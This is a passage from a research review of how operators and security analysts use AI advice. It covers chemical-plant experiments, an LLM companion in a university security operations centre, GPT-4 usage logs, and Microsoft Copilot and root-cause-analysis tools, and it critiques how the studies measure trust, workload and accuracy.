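Abbas and colleagues compared 47 people who used on-screen procedures with or without the AI. These are almost certainly the last two groups of the 92, because the plant, faults and screens are the same, two groups of 23 make 46, which is close to 47, and one of the 47 has the participant number 96. The paper does not say that they are the same people, and the group sizes it gives, 23 and 25, add up to 48, not 47. It is still safest to treat the two analyses as one experiment and not to count any agreement between them as a replication.

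The researchers used three instruments to measure workload and situation awareness:

- NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX): after each fault, people rate its mental, physical and time demands, their effort, their frustration and how well they performed. A higher score means a higher workload.
- Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART): after each fault, people rate ten aspects of the situation and their own attention. The usual score is understanding − (demand − supply), where demand is how unstable, complex and variable the situation was, and supply is how much attention they had available.
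- Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM): during each fault, a researcher asks what needs attention, why it is happening and what will happen next, and scores each answer from 1 to 5. The simulation keeps running.

SART measures how aware people feel, so someone who missed an important alarm without realizing it could still give high ratings. SPAM tests what people can explain, but some participants found its questions intrusive when they were short of time.

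Averaged over the three faults, the AI group reported a lower workload than the on-screen group and scored lower on both measures of awareness. Abbas and colleagues plot these scores on a scale from 0 to 1 but do not list group averages, so it is hard to tell how large the differences are. The significant results they report are correlations between measures. *Managing the unexpected* uses the workload scores only to predict errors, so it does not show how workload differed between the four groups.

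The table sets out the evidence for each of the main claims about AI support.

| Claim | Supporting measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Better performance | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms | Little sign of it in the alarm flood |
| Lower workload | NASA-TLX, smaller pupils, slower pulse | Higher skin conductance, often a sign of stress |
| Lower situation awareness | SART and SPAM | Different SPAM questions for the AI group |
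| Over-reliance | Eye tracking, which showed people looking mainly at the suggestions | No measure of how people respond to wrong advice |

Whether the claim about workload holds also depends on the fault. In the alarm flood, the AI group's reported workload went up and its accuracy went down. Abbas and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to fail when a situation becomes too complex for them to follow the recommendations precisely.

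The paper contradicts itself on situation awareness. Its results and discussion report that awareness was lower with the AI, while its abstract and conclusion say it was higher. The paper also prints the SART formula as demand minus supply, which would mean that a lower score indicates better awareness. This may be only a misprint, as the paper refers to the earlier study for the method, but it leaves the direction of the result in doubt.

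The SPAM scores have a different problem because the groups answered different questions. Researchers asked the AI group what the AI's suggestion was about and whether it was clear, but asked the other groups which of two alarms they should check first, and why. Somebody could answer the AI questions well by reading the suggestion box, without understanding what was happening in the tank. The AI group also got its first question as early as the second minute, compared with about the sixth for many other participants. Abbas and colleagues found that people who followed the agent's values closely scored higher on SPAM, which is hardly surprising because some of the questions were about the suggestions.

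The warning about over-reliance is plausible, but the experiment could not test it. The researchers treated the agent's values as optimal and measured participants' errors partly by how far they departed from those values. A participant who always followed the agent would have made no errors by that measure. An experiment could detect over-reliance only if some of the agent's recommendations were wrong.

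Workload and awareness seem to be related to failure. When Amazu and colleagues added the questionnaire scores to their regression, high workload and low SART scores were both associated with more errors, and the type of support no longer improved the prediction. But participants filled in the questionnaires after each fault. Someone who has just let a reactor overheat is likely to say that the task was hard and the situation confusing, so the failure may have caused the ratings.

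### Trust and predicted failure

Participants in the AI group rated their trust in the system once, after all three faults. Those who trusted it more had reacted faster, with a correlation stronger than 0.4, and had slower pulses. Trust may have made people faster, or people who had already done well with the AI may have rated it more highly afterwards.

One participant followed the on-screen procedures instead of using the AI and failed, but still reported more trust in the AI than a participant who had relied on it. Abbas and colleagues suggest that this person thought the AI's advice would have led to a better result. This is only one case, but it illustrates Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance. Researchers using only a survey would have counted this person as a supporter of the AI, even though this person had not used it.

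Abbas and colleagues also trained a model to recognise when a participant was about to fail in the alarm flood, using the plant's readings, alarms and control actions, and report an accuracy of 95.8%. They propose that such a system could offer to take over when it predicts a failure, and do so once the operator confirms. However, the operator would have to assess the takeover when they were least able to, and approval could become a formality. The researchers leave a live trial to future work.

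### Judging recommendations on a power grid

In the chemical plant, the written procedure provides a standard for judging people's performance. Many recovery decisions have no such standard. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem in power grids. Grid operators regularly check whether losing any single piece of equipment would overload another, and plan what to do if it would. Several plans may work. The researchers, at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, studied an early neural network that recommends such plans.

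The researchers scored decisions in three ways. Completion time runs from when the operator learns of the problem to when they carry out a plan. The action penalty increases with the number of switches and generators the operator uses and how much they change generation. The system penalty adds up how far each component is outside its operating limits. An operator who clears an overload with two switches therefore scores better than one who needs ten, whether or not the AI recommended either plan.

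The method used by Wenskovitch and colleagues also measures mental workload, using NASA-TLX and heart rate variability, which tends to fall as workload rises. A trust questionnaire separates beliefs about the system, such as whether it is reliable and understandable, from faith in it and personal attachment to it. Interviews help to explain the scores. The pilot study had only one participant, so it demonstrates the method but can't show how grid operators in general respond to AI advice. The tool was at an early stage in 2022.

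Researchers could adapt the scoring to cyber recovery by counting the machines that a plan takes offline and measuring how much service is still missing at each point. Operators would then get credit for rejecting a bad plan, which they would not get if they were scored on how far their decisions were from the AI's recommendation.

### Applying the results to operators under attack

Most of the 92 participants were master's students in chemical engineering, and some were doctoral candidates or professors. Students are common in this kind of research. Abbas and colleagues cite a nuclear plant experiment by Hsieh and colleagues (2012) in which a support system reduced errors by 25%, and its 32 participants were also graduate students. Experienced operators may use the advice differently. Of six people whose behaviour Abbas and colleagues examined closely, the one most familiar with the industry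 preferred the on-screen procedures, while the least familiar preferred the AI. Six people are too few to establish a pattern, but a veteran crew might well rely on the AI less than the students did.

The experiment was also too short to show the gradual effects that concerned Bainbridge. Participants had about two hours with the plant, including training. They had no time to grow complacent after months of good advice, and they had no manual skills from years of practice to lose.

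These experiments differ from a cyberattack most in the reliability of the readings. Both the AI and the operator depend on the readings, and an attacker inside the control network may be able to falsify them. In the earlier example, suppose the nitrogen supply has failed, but false readings make this look only 20% likely and a control fault 80% likely. The expected utility of switching to the backup falls from 84 to 36, and that of adjusting the valve rises from 28 to 82. The system therefore recommends adjusting a valve on an empty supply line while the tank loses pressure.

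Checking the agent's value against the influence diagram's range would not reveal the deception, because the diagram uses the same falsified readings. The operator's screens would display them too, so the advice would seem to fit the situation. A field operator could expose the false readings by checking a mechanical gauge on the tank, if someone in the control room thought to ask. The participants in Turin had no reason to suspect an attack, so their results do not show how long it would take someone to ask.

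## Researchers embedded in security operations centres

An analyst in a security operations centre (SOC) has to sign the report that closes a ticket, however much an AI system contributed to it. Some researchers study this work by taking jobs as analysts, a method called participant observation. They learn the procedures, work shifts and keep field notes, and they see habits that colleagues might not think to mention in an interview.

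Five papers from 2026 report this kind of fieldwork with LLM tools, but they appear to cover only two SOCs. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the main account of the first, at a large university, and *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* (Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou) describes an earlier test there. The case study in *Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming for Adaptive and Agile Cyber Security Operation Centers* (Albanese, Ou and colleagues, 2026) almost certainly describes the same SOC, although its lead author works at George Mason University. Its tickets came from a university SOC at a co-author's organisation, the AI tool has much the same design, and Banstola and Al Faisal are among its authors.

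The other SOC belongs to a multinational company. Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues describe it in two papers, *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) and *Non-Disruptive Disruption*. Xinming Ou of the University of South Florida co-authored all five papers, so the studies of the two sites are not independent.

### A companion for routine tickets

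Two PhD students joined the university SOC as first-tier analysts for a study that lasted about 14 months. The SOC employed 10 to 20 student analysts at a time, each for 10 to 20 hours a week, along with two full-time analysts and two managers.

The researchers found that analysts spent most of their time collecting facts and little judging them. For example, if an alert shows that a university address contacted a suspicious server, the analyst looks up the server's reputation, searches the SIEM for the internal machine behind the connection, identifies the device from address records, and then finds its owner. Each system has its own login and query format, so the analyst copies a result from one browser tab, pastes it into the next and waits.

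The researchers built an AI companion to do these lookups. It is an LLM agent, a program in which the language model chooses each query based on the previous result, then drafts a report with a verdict, the evidence and a recommendation. It can read the SOC's systems but not change them, so a mistaken run wastes time but can't block an address or close a ticket. The language models ran on a single machine inside the SOC, which kept sensitive data on the premises.

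Analysts could see every query and its raw result, ask follow-up questions, and edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that set the order of the investigation and the report's layout. The researchers first used the companion themselves, then offered it to experienced analysts for the last four months. Six of the ten analysts working in that period used it, and Banstola and colleagues analysed the 108 tickets they ran through it between late April and the end of July 2026. Three of the six handled 100 of those tickets.

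### Keeping the evidence and changing the judgement

For each ticket, the researchers compared the companion's draft with the report the analyst filed.

| Part of the draft | Tickets where the analyst kept it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Some or all of the text | 98 | 91% |
| Verdict | 72 | 67% |
| Recommendation | 74 | 69% |

They also scored how similar each filed report was to its draft. Identical wording scores 100%, while a report written independently scores about 50% because it mentions the same addresses and machines. The median was 96.7%. Analysts seldom edited a draft heavily. They filed 35 drafts word for word and wrote 10 reports from scratch, and most of the other reports were either nearly identical to the draft or almost entirely new.

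Analysts who disagreed with a recommendation usually kept the investigation behind it. In 34 tickets, they removed the companion's proposed action, such as isolating a machine, and filed a report recommending no action. The median similarity in these tickets was still 94.2%, compared with 97.2% in the others. The analysts kept the log entries and reputation checks and cut the last few sentences.

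This fits Lee and See's idea of functional specificity, because analysts relied on the companion more for evidence than for decisions. Neither a questionnaire with a single trust rating nor a log of only whether the analyst used the draft would show this difference.

The 69% figure overstates how often analysts accepted advice to act. In 38 tickets, the companion judged the alert benign and recommended doing nothing, and analysts kept all 38 recommendations. In the other 70, they kept the recommendation 36 times (51%) and removed the proposed action 34 times, including two cases where someone had already taken it. A recovery planner's output consists of actions, so the 51% figure is a better guide to how people might treat its advice, although blocking an address is a much smaller decision than rebuilding a network.

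The next table compares the verdicts. A few of its cells follow by subtraction from the published totals.

| Companion's verdict | Closed as benign | Closed as uncertain | Closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts changed 36 verdicts, making 34 of them less serious. Because most alerts are false alarms, analysts with good local knowledge would make changes like these, but so would analysts who wanted to close tickets quickly.

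In the 26 tickets that went from uncertain to benign, analysts also deleted the companion's statement that it was unsure. Fifteen of these tickets came from one type of alert, about Cloudflare tunnels, which make a computer inside a network reachable from outside. Attackers use such tunnels to control infected machines, but students also set them up for their own projects. The analysts knew that students did this and the companion had no way to look it up, so Banstola and colleagues reasonably blame the companion's lack of background knowledge rather than its reasoning.

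If an analyst deletes the doubt and the same computer triggers another alert a month later, the next analyst will find a settled case and no sign that the evidence left a question open. It would be safer to replace the doubt with the reason for dismissing it, for instance that students on this network often run tunnels. A colleague could then see that the reason didn't apply if the computer belonged to the payroll office.

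In seven tickets, the companion classified the alert as malicious and the analyst classified it as benign. The researchers attribute one of these disagreements to a clear error by the companion. A computer had contacted a legitimate service that shows visitors their public internet address. Some malware uses the same service, so the alert included a link to a malware sample as background. The companion reported the malware as if it were on the computer, although it had written in the same draft that it found no matching activity there.

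The researchers consider the other six to be matters of judgement. In four of them, the firewall had already dropped the incoming traffic, and the analysts saw no remaining threat. The companion gave more weight to the traffic's resemblance to known malicious commands.

### Screenshots from the source

At first, the companion reported the results of its lookups as text. The text was correct, but analysts would not rely on it, and one insisted on repeating every query by hand. Because analysts attached screenshots of source pages to their own reports, the researchers added a browser that opened the page behind each lookup and saved an image of it. The language model could produce only text, so it could not have invented the image.

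The first ticket with these screenshots dates from 28 May. Analysts used the companion for about 1.4% of the SOC's tickets in the first four weeks and 47.9% in the last four. Median similarity between draft and report rose from 50.0% to 96.7%, but only three tickets came before the change, so this comparison is little more than an anecdote, and Banstola and colleagues call it descriptive. The growth in use is better evidence because it covers all the SOC's tickets, but it may also reflect analysts getting used to the companion and the researchers' revision of the default prompt in July.

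The result fits Fok and Weld's argument that people benefit from output they can verify. Convenience could also explain it, because analysts already attached screenshots and the companion now took them. Analysts kept at least some of its images in 95 of the 105 later tickets, which shows that the images were useful in a report but not that anyone examined them. A study could separate the two explanations by letting some analysts view the images but not paste them.

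Screenshots also confirm only a narrow kind of claim. In the mistaken malware case, a genuine screenshot of the page about the malware sample would have shown that the file was dangerous, but not whether it was on the computer.

Banstola and colleagues describe a similar mistake in their earlier test. An alert warned of a possible SQL injection, an attempt to slip commands into a website's database. The companion relied on the alert's label and the sender's bad reputation, called the traffic malicious, and recommended isolating the web server. When told to read the traffic, it found that a request for an image file with "Reverse(1)" in its name had set off the alert. The reputation result was real, but neither it nor a screenshot could show what the request was for.

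### Prompts written by analysts

Analysts could save their own versions of the system prompt. The researchers also revised the default prompt midway through the period, changing only the report's layout.

| Prompt | Tickets | Median similarity | Mean similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original default | 38 | 69.8% | 76.1% |
| Revised default | 15 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| Written by an analyst | 55 | 98.2% | 91.1% |

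Banstola and colleagues conclude that analysts became more comfortable trusting the companion as they shaped its behaviour. The similarity scores can't establish this, because a prompt that tells the model to write a report the way the analyst does will raise similarity even if trust stays the same. A change of layout alone seems to have produced most of the gain. The groups may also include different analysts and alerts.

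A familiar format reduces the review burden because an analyst can check it faster. But the prompt also determines when the companion abandons a line of inquiry. If an analyst removes a check they think is pointless, the companion will miss the same things the analyst misses.

Analysts started again in a new thread on 14 tickets and changed the prompt on nine of them. Restarting makes sense after a failed lookup, but if an analyst reruns a case until the draft matches their own view, the companion no longer provides a second opinion.

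### How much time it saved

The companion recorded the time from loading a ticket to closing it. The SOC had no such record for tickets that analysts handled without it, so the researchers asked the analysts for estimates before the companion was introduced. They later asked the analysts how much time it saved.

| Analyst | Tickets | Median time with companion | Estimated time by hand | Estimated saving |
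|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 42 | 9.9 min | 10–20 min | About half |
| A3 | 39 | 7.6 min | About 15 min, up to an hour if unfamiliar | About 40% |
| A5 | 19 | 20.6 min | 8 min if routine, 20–30 min if complex | 10 min per ticket |

Banstola and colleagues estimate a time saving of 30 to 50%. The measured times probably overstate the work involved because they include interruptions, but the estimates for manual work come from memory, and analysts chose which tickets to give the companion. A5's claim to save 10 minutes shows how uncertain the comparison is. A routine ticket takes 8 minutes, so the claim makes sense only if A5 used the companion mainly for complex cases.

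In the earlier test by Banstola and colleagues, a researcher who had helped build the companion handled each of eight tickets twice, once with it and once without. The manual attempts took 105 minutes in total and the assisted ones 68, a reduction of 36%, which Banstola and colleagues round up to about 40%.

The companion reduced the time by 56% when the researcher worked by hand first, but by only 4% when the companion went first, because the researcher then already knew the answer on the manual attempt. The companion took longer on one ticket, which the paper attributes to the order of the attempts. The same effect favours the companion in the four tickets where manual work came first, so it also inflates the 56% figure.

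Comparing only first attempts avoids the problem. First attempts averaged about 10 minutes with the companion and 16 without it, a reduction of 37%, though each average covers just four tickets and the tickets differed between the two conditions. A saving of around a third on routine alerts is therefore plausible for people who know the tool well. The builders acknowledge that their own familiarity with the tool probably biased the result.

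### Whether the analysts stayed vigilant

Banstola and colleagues argue that their observations ease the concern that analysts will trust AI too much. In one example, a ticket about a tunnel, the companion named a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any lookup. The address looked like every other finding in the draft, but the analyst asked where it had come from, which exposed the fabrication.

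The analyst caught the only fabrication that the researchers recorded in the 108 tickets, but one case is too few to estimate how often analysts catch them. In the small case study by Albanese and colleagues, a version that used a different model invented indicators or made irrelevant connections in two of ten tickets, and sometimes looked up addresses that did not belong to the case. The later model may be more reliable, or the researchers may have missed some of its fabrications. If the true rate of fabrication is now near 1%, analysts face the kind of rare error that reviewers tend to overlook.

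Other figures support the claim better. In 51 of the 108 tickets, the final report contained at least one image that the companion had not captured, so analysts often gathered their own evidence. They also changed a third of the verdicts, so they were not accepting everything the companion produced. Analysts may have added some of the images to fill gaps rather than to test the draft, since in 12 tickets they had to supply details about a device, user or message that the companion had not found.

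The study's main weakness is that nobody checked the verdicts independently. Analysts read the companion's draft before deciding, so their decisions can't serve as the correct answers. They left all 38 of its benign verdicts unchanged. If the companion missed an attack, that attack could be in one of those tickets, and the analyst's agreement would count as a match.

The conditions also encouraged caution. Analysts used the companion voluntarily and could avoid using it on cases they expected it to handle badly. Managers limited it to experienced analysts, all with at least six months in the SOC, to reduce the risk of missed errors. It had no official approval, so analysts used it at their own risk. They also knew researchers were studying what they did. A SOC that makes a similar tool standard for new staff would remove most of these protections.

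A2, who had handled more of the tickets than anyone else, also showed a sign of growing dependence, saying towards the end, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." This may mean only that A2 no longer wanted to copy addresses between browser tabs. In an interview, A2 said that the time saved allowed deeper analysis. But someone who never works unaided gets less practice at finding evidence, which was Bainbridge's concern about automated plants. They also have no recent manual cases to compare with the companion's.

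The paper suggests hiring independent analysts to redo some tickets. That would help, but the sample is too small to show that closing tickets this way is safe. Analysts closed 71 of the 108 tickets as benign. If 2% of such tickets concealed a real attack, a perfect recheck of the 71 would still have about a one in four chance of finding none.

### Developing tools inside a company

For the company study, two PhD students spent the second half of 2025 with the security team. The 18 participants ranged from analysts to the chief information security officer. Everyone worked remotely, so the researchers watched through video meetings, shared screens and messages, which made it harder to notice what people did outside scheduled meetings. To compensate, the researchers handled alerts themselves and later helped track which computers had stopped reporting to the company's security software.

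An employee whom Hahn and colleagues call the internal advocate introduced the researchers to the company. Early on, mentioning this person or copying them into an email was enough to get a request approved. Later, staff began to contact the researchers directly. This access depended on trust in people and is not evidence of how accurate the researchers' software was.

The researchers built three LLM tools, and each ran into a different problem.

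| Tool | Purpose | Early problem | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query builder | Writes searches for the SIEM | Poor queries with generic or invented values | Analysts added alert logs and their own examples |
| Root cause analysis | Drafts an account of how an incident happened | Few past reports to draw on | Analysts tried it on real incidents and suggested changes |
| Asset discovery | Finds computers that have stopped reporting and drafts emails to their owners | No permission for the LLM to fetch internal data | Permission did not come, and analysts supplied the data by hand |

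The query builder is the clearest example of how opinion changed. The first version used examples from the security vendor's website and only one from the researchers' own work. Its queries were often poor, and analysts complained that it disrupted their work. They were willing to contribute better examples but had no time to write them down until the SOC director required it. After the examples were added and analysts could paste in alert details, they reported using the tool more. The director's instruction therefore contributed to the change, along with the better output.

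According to Hahn and colleagues, analysts treated the tools' output as provisional. They considered whether they could understand it quickly, whether similar questions got consistent answers, and whether checking it took more effort than it saved. The paper calls the outcome "trust-calibrated", but calibration depends on how often a system is right, and the researchers did not measure accuracy on real incidents. Their model tests used five sample queries and mainly measured whether the model selected the right tool and how long it took.

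One new recruit reported starting investigations with the root cause tool, to work out an approach and understand what had caused the alert. The recruit thought the tool could help train others. It might, but someone who starts with an AI's explanation may look mainly for evidence that fits it, and a recruit has little experience to judge it by. The university SOC withheld its companion from newer analysts for a similar reason.

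As a safeguard, the root cause tool's instructions tell the model to state when information is missing instead of guessing, and to list its assumptions. This helps the first reader, but later readers may never see these warnings. At the university, analysts deleted the companion's statements of uncertainty from a quarter of the reports.

The researchers worried that people would stop using the tools once the research team left. *Non-Disruptive Disruption* reports that, a month later, two of three analysts said the tools were still in use. One said that analysts turned to them when needed, which suggests occasional use rather than dependence. Hahn and colleagues call this sustained adoption, but that term is generous because the evidence is three people's answers after one month.

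### When the observers built the tool

The researchers could see why people rejected a tool and what it took to change their minds. An experiment with a fixed version of the university's companion would have shown that analysts ignored correct text, and the experimenters might have concluded that the analysts distrusted AI. The embedded researchers had written the same reports themselves and realised that a report needed pictures of its sources. A laboratory task would not have included the company's AI governance team, which stopped the asset discovery tool from collecting its own data, or a director who had to order busy analysts to write examples. Usage logs such as those from the security company eSentire cover more analysts but can't show what happened away from the screen.

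The same closeness creates bias, because analysts were giving opinions to colleagues who had built the tool and were still improving it. A6, who joined in the last two weeks and used the companion on three tickets, said it was "hard to find a critique". The companion may have been that good by then, but people also tend to be polite to colleagues on their shift.

The two researchers who worked in the university SOC also classified the results. They agreed on 99% of decisions on tickets they coded separately, so they evidently applied the same rules, but they could still have been lenient in the same way. This matters most where they had to interpret a case, as when they judged only one of the seven conflicting verdicts to be a clear error by the companion.

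Some of the evidence is less exposed to this bias. Analysts' deletions of recommendations are recorded, and builders who wanted to flatter their tool would have been unlikely to report that analysts removed its proposed action in a third of the tickets. The estimates of time saved and the favourable comments deserve more caution.

Both teams also had a resident developer who fixed whatever annoyed the analysts, which most SOCs lack. Banstola and colleagues propose testing how well a companion designed for one SOC works in another with minimal help from its developers. A sharp fall in use would suggest that much of the success came from having the developers on the team.

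## Usage logs and performance data from working security teams

The university fieldwork covered 108 tickets, while records from security and technology companies run to thousands of queries and incidents.

### What analysts asked GPT-4

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts worked at eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' systems around the clock. They volunteered for the trial and chose what to ask.

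Analysts asked about computer commands in 31% of queries, typically pasting in an unfamiliar one and asking what it did. Another 22% were requests for GPT-4 to write or edit text, such as "make this better", and 11% concerned code. About 5% were greetings, thanks and other chat, and a few of the longer conversations seem to have been about CVs or performance reviews.

About 93% of exchanges contained three or fewer queries, if each standalone query counts as an exchange. About 41% of the queries stood alone, and the rest formed 532 conversations, three-quarters of which contained only two or three queries.

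Usage was very uneven. Singh and colleagues classed 34 analysts as light users, 10 as moderate and one as heavy. The heavy user sent about 600 queries, nearly a fifth of the total, although Singh and colleagues give the share as 17%. The most common tasks were the same without this person or without the ten most active analysts, but the growth in use, from fewer than 10 queries a day to more than 30, came mainly from 11 people.

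### Whether analysts kept the decision

Analysts asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in about 4% of queries (roughly 120). Among the queries about commands, the share was 3%, and only seven analysts made such requests. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts wanted evidence and kept the authority to decide. CSIRO (2025), the Australian science agency that ran the study with eSentire, also presented the 4% figure as a sign that analysts preferred to make their own decisions.

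The tool's limits could explain the figure equally well. GPT-4 had no access to the internet or to eSentire's internal systems, and company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential data. It couldn't check who owned a laptop or whether an account had logged in from a particular country before, so asking it whether an alert was a real attack would often have been pointless. By contrast, the companion built by Banstola and colleagues could search the SOC's systems, and analysts kept two-thirds of its verdicts.

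An explanation can also influence a decision without giving a formal verdict. GPT-4's replies about commands often pointed out suspicious behaviour and recommended what to do next. Suppose an analyst asks what a command does, GPT-4 wrongly describes it as part of a routine software update, and the analyst closes the alert. The log would record a request for an explanation followed by a human decision, although the AI's mistake determined the outcome.

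Singh and colleagues did not rate the quality of GPT-4's answers and had no data on the accuracy of the investigations, so the logs can't show how often analysts believed wrong answers. A few cases suggest how analysts reacted to mistakes they noticed. One stopped using GPT-4 after two wrong answers in a row, while two others continued for months despite apparent errors.

The study is best read as a record of early use. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the analysts had to open it in a separate browser window. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that its novelty may have attracted some of them. eSentire also helped fund the research. In August 2025, CSIRO announced a follow-up using two years of data and the analysts' accounts of their experience, but it does not appear to have published it yet. Lochner and Keplinger (2025), in *Collaborative Intelligence*, examined the topics of LLM use in live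 security operations, but their paper appeared three days before the announcement and is not the follow-up.

### Security Copilot and the time to resolve incidents

In *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, Bono, Grana and Xu (2024) used Microsoft data to study 95,522 incidents from March to August 2024 at 89 organisations that used Security Copilot and 88 that did not. They matched each adopter with the non-adopter whose estimated likelihood of buying Copilot was closest, based on industry, country, number of security licences and other characteristics.

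They then used difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed. In an invented example, adopters' average time to resolve an incident falls from 100 minutes to 63, while the other group's falls from 100 to 90. Dividing the adopters' ratio of 0.63 by the other group's 0.90 gives 0.70, so adoption is associated with a 30% reduction. The method removes the effects of anything that changes both groups equally, such as a month of easier attacks.

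The table shows the actual estimates. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if adoption had no effect.

| Time since adoption | Time to resolve, relative to non-adopters | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 3% longer | 0.82 |
| Two months | 13% shorter | 0.40 |
| Three months or more | 30% shorter | 0.049 |

Only the last result is statistically significant, and barely so. Its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of less than 1% to about 51%. Bono and colleagues also report ten estimates from variations on the model. All show reductions of 22% to 34%, but only two are significant at the 5% level.

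Delayed gains would make sense if teams need time to learn the tool. But adopters may also have differed from non-adopters in ways that the matching did not account for. Bono and colleagues give the example of a SOC that buys Copilot because its budget has grown. It might also hire more analysts, who would shorten the work with or without AI. Organisations that expected the greatest benefit were also more likely to pay for Copilot. The study required at least 200 uses of Copilot, which would exclude organisations that tried it briefly and gave up.

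All three researchers worked at Microsoft, which sells the product. They acknowledge these weaknesses but treat similar savings in experiments as reassuring, such as the roughly 30% in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (2024). The similarity does not remove the selection problem, because the experiments involved different people and tasks.

The study also measured adoption by organisation, not by incident. After an organisation first used Copilot, all its eligible incidents counted as "after adoption", even if no analyst used Copilot on them. The main analysis included only incidents that analysts resolved within 12 hours of opening them. This limit excludes recoveries that last weeks, so the result has little bearing on incidents that would need a recovery planner.

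### What "positive" feedback measures

*AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) evaluates a feature that is closer to a recovery planner because it recommends actions. Copilot Guided Response grades an incident as a true positive, a false positive or a "benign positive", an incident that is merely informational. It also finds similar past incidents and can recommend containing a user account, isolating a device or stopping a virtual machine. The grades and actions come from a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, not from an LLM.

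Microsoft trains the model on grades and actions from its customers' analysts. The 87% triage precision that Freitas and Gharib report measures agreement with those analysts, who may be wrong. Microsoft retrains the model every week, and the published training steps do not separate grades analysts chose independently from grades they chose after seeing a recommendation. If analysts accept a wrong grade often enough, the model could learn it as correct.

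The table shows a test on 9,160 past incidents from one region.

| Analyst's grade | Model: true positive | Model: benign positive | Model: false positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive | 929 | 170 | 50 |
| Benign positive | 62 | 4,748 | 45 |
| False positive | 66 | 221 | 2,869 |

The model graded 220 of the 1,149 true positives, or 19%, as harmless. Freitas and Gharib call this error rare and put it at 2.4%, but they divide the 220 by all 9,160 incidents, most of which were not attacks. The live product shows only recommendations that meet a 90% precision threshold, and these cover 41% of incidents, so its error rate may be lower.

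An analyst would still have trouble finding the mistakes. The model graded 8,103 incidents in the test as harmless, and only about one in 37 of these was a true positive.

The action recommendations reached 99% precision in tests on alerts for which analysts had already taken one of the three actions. The tests measured whether the model chose the same action, which is easier than deciding whether to act at all. Analysts take no action on most alerts, so knowing whether to act is much more useful than knowing which action an analyst would choose, especially if isolating a machine would interrupt an important service.

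After the product's launch, 89% of users' responses were "positive", based on whether they confirmed or dismissed a recommendation. Freitas and Gharib, who also worked at Microsoft, do not report how many recommendations received no response or how many of the confirmed ones were right. The 89% measures reliance among people who responded, and it does not apply to the later Microsoft agent in *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026), which searches for attacks in the background instead of advising an analyst on a case.

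### AI diagnosis of service outages

Site reliability engineers keep large online services running. Most of their incidents are outages with no attacker, but like security teams, they have to find a cause under time pressure and decide how to restore service. Several companies now give them AI tools for root-cause analysis.

*Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool at Meta that reads records, tests possible causes and reports its findings, but leaves repairs to engineers. *KRCA* (2026) covers a similar tool at the video company Kuaishou. The review *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) summarises results for a third tool, XiHe.

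| Tool | Incidents | Reported accuracy | Reported time saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diviner | Several thousand assisted, some of them scored | Exact cause in 45%, useful direction in 60% | 52% less time from detection to mitigation |
| KRCA | 483 | Service and failure type both right in 82% | 77% less time to find the cause |
| XiHe | More than 3,000 | 94.6% | 25.8% less time to find the cause |

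These accuracy figures are not comparable, because naming the failed service and the general type of fault is easier than identifying the exact mechanism. The time savings are not comparable either, because they cover different stages. Finding the cause is also only part of recovery. In *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark with overlapping faults, AI agents often located the fault but rarely repaired it in time as the load increased, and the best system scored 41.3 out of 100.

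At Kuaishou, the average time to find the cause of a failure fell from 52 minutes to 11.8 after the company introduced KRCA. There was no control group, so easier failures or better monitoring could account for some of the change. The engineers responsible for the affected services determined the correct causes in reviews afterwards. If they had already seen KRCA's report, it may have influenced which cause they accepted.

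Meta compared assisted incidents with unassisted ones. An incident counted as assisted if its record showed that Diviner had run, whether or not an engineer read the output. The 52% reduction applies to teams whose experts had written diagnostic instructions for Diviner, while other teams saw 0 to 10%. Good instructions probably make the tool better, but teams that write them may also be better organised. Ghosh and colleagues, who all worked at Meta, note that staffing and the mix of incidents could also have affected the result.

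None of the three sources gives an acceptance rate for diagnoses. Ghosh and colleagues report that the owners of Diviner's instructions approved 90% of the proposed updates that had passed automated checks. Kuaishou asked five engineers to rate 30 reports, and their average rating for usefulness was 4.1 out of 5. Neither figure measures how engineers responded when the tool blamed the wrong service. At Meta, that response matters in the 40% of scored cases where Diviner did not provide even a useful direction.

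*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* reports that every production report it reviewed came from the operator that built the tool, and that nobody has independently replicated the results. Comparable logs of plant staff using AI recovery advice do not seem to exist.

### Why faster closure can hide worse decisions

Engineers repairing an online service get some feedback because they can see whether it works again, but a security team that wrongly closes an alert may get none until someone discovers the damage.

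Suppose an analyst needs 10 minutes to investigate each of the 9,160 incidents in Microsoft's test, but only one minute to accept the model's grade without checking. Accepting every grade would cut the average time by 90% but miss 19% of the real attacks. Those misses would also improve the time figures, since real attacks usually take longer to resolve than false alarms. A team recovering from an attack could similarly finish sooner by restoring a server before confirming that the attacker no longer has access.

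Acceptance rates have a similar problem, because they don't measure how well a team separates correct recommendations from wrong ones. Suppose two teams each receive 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and each accepts 890, for an acceptance rate of 89%. The first team's 890 are all correct, while the second team's include 89 of the 100 wrong ones.

To tell these teams apart, a SOC would need to record more than the final click:

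| Log field | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The exact AI output, model version and time displayed | What the analyst knew when deciding |
| The analyst's own verdict before seeing the AI's, for a sample of cases | Whether the advice changed the decision |
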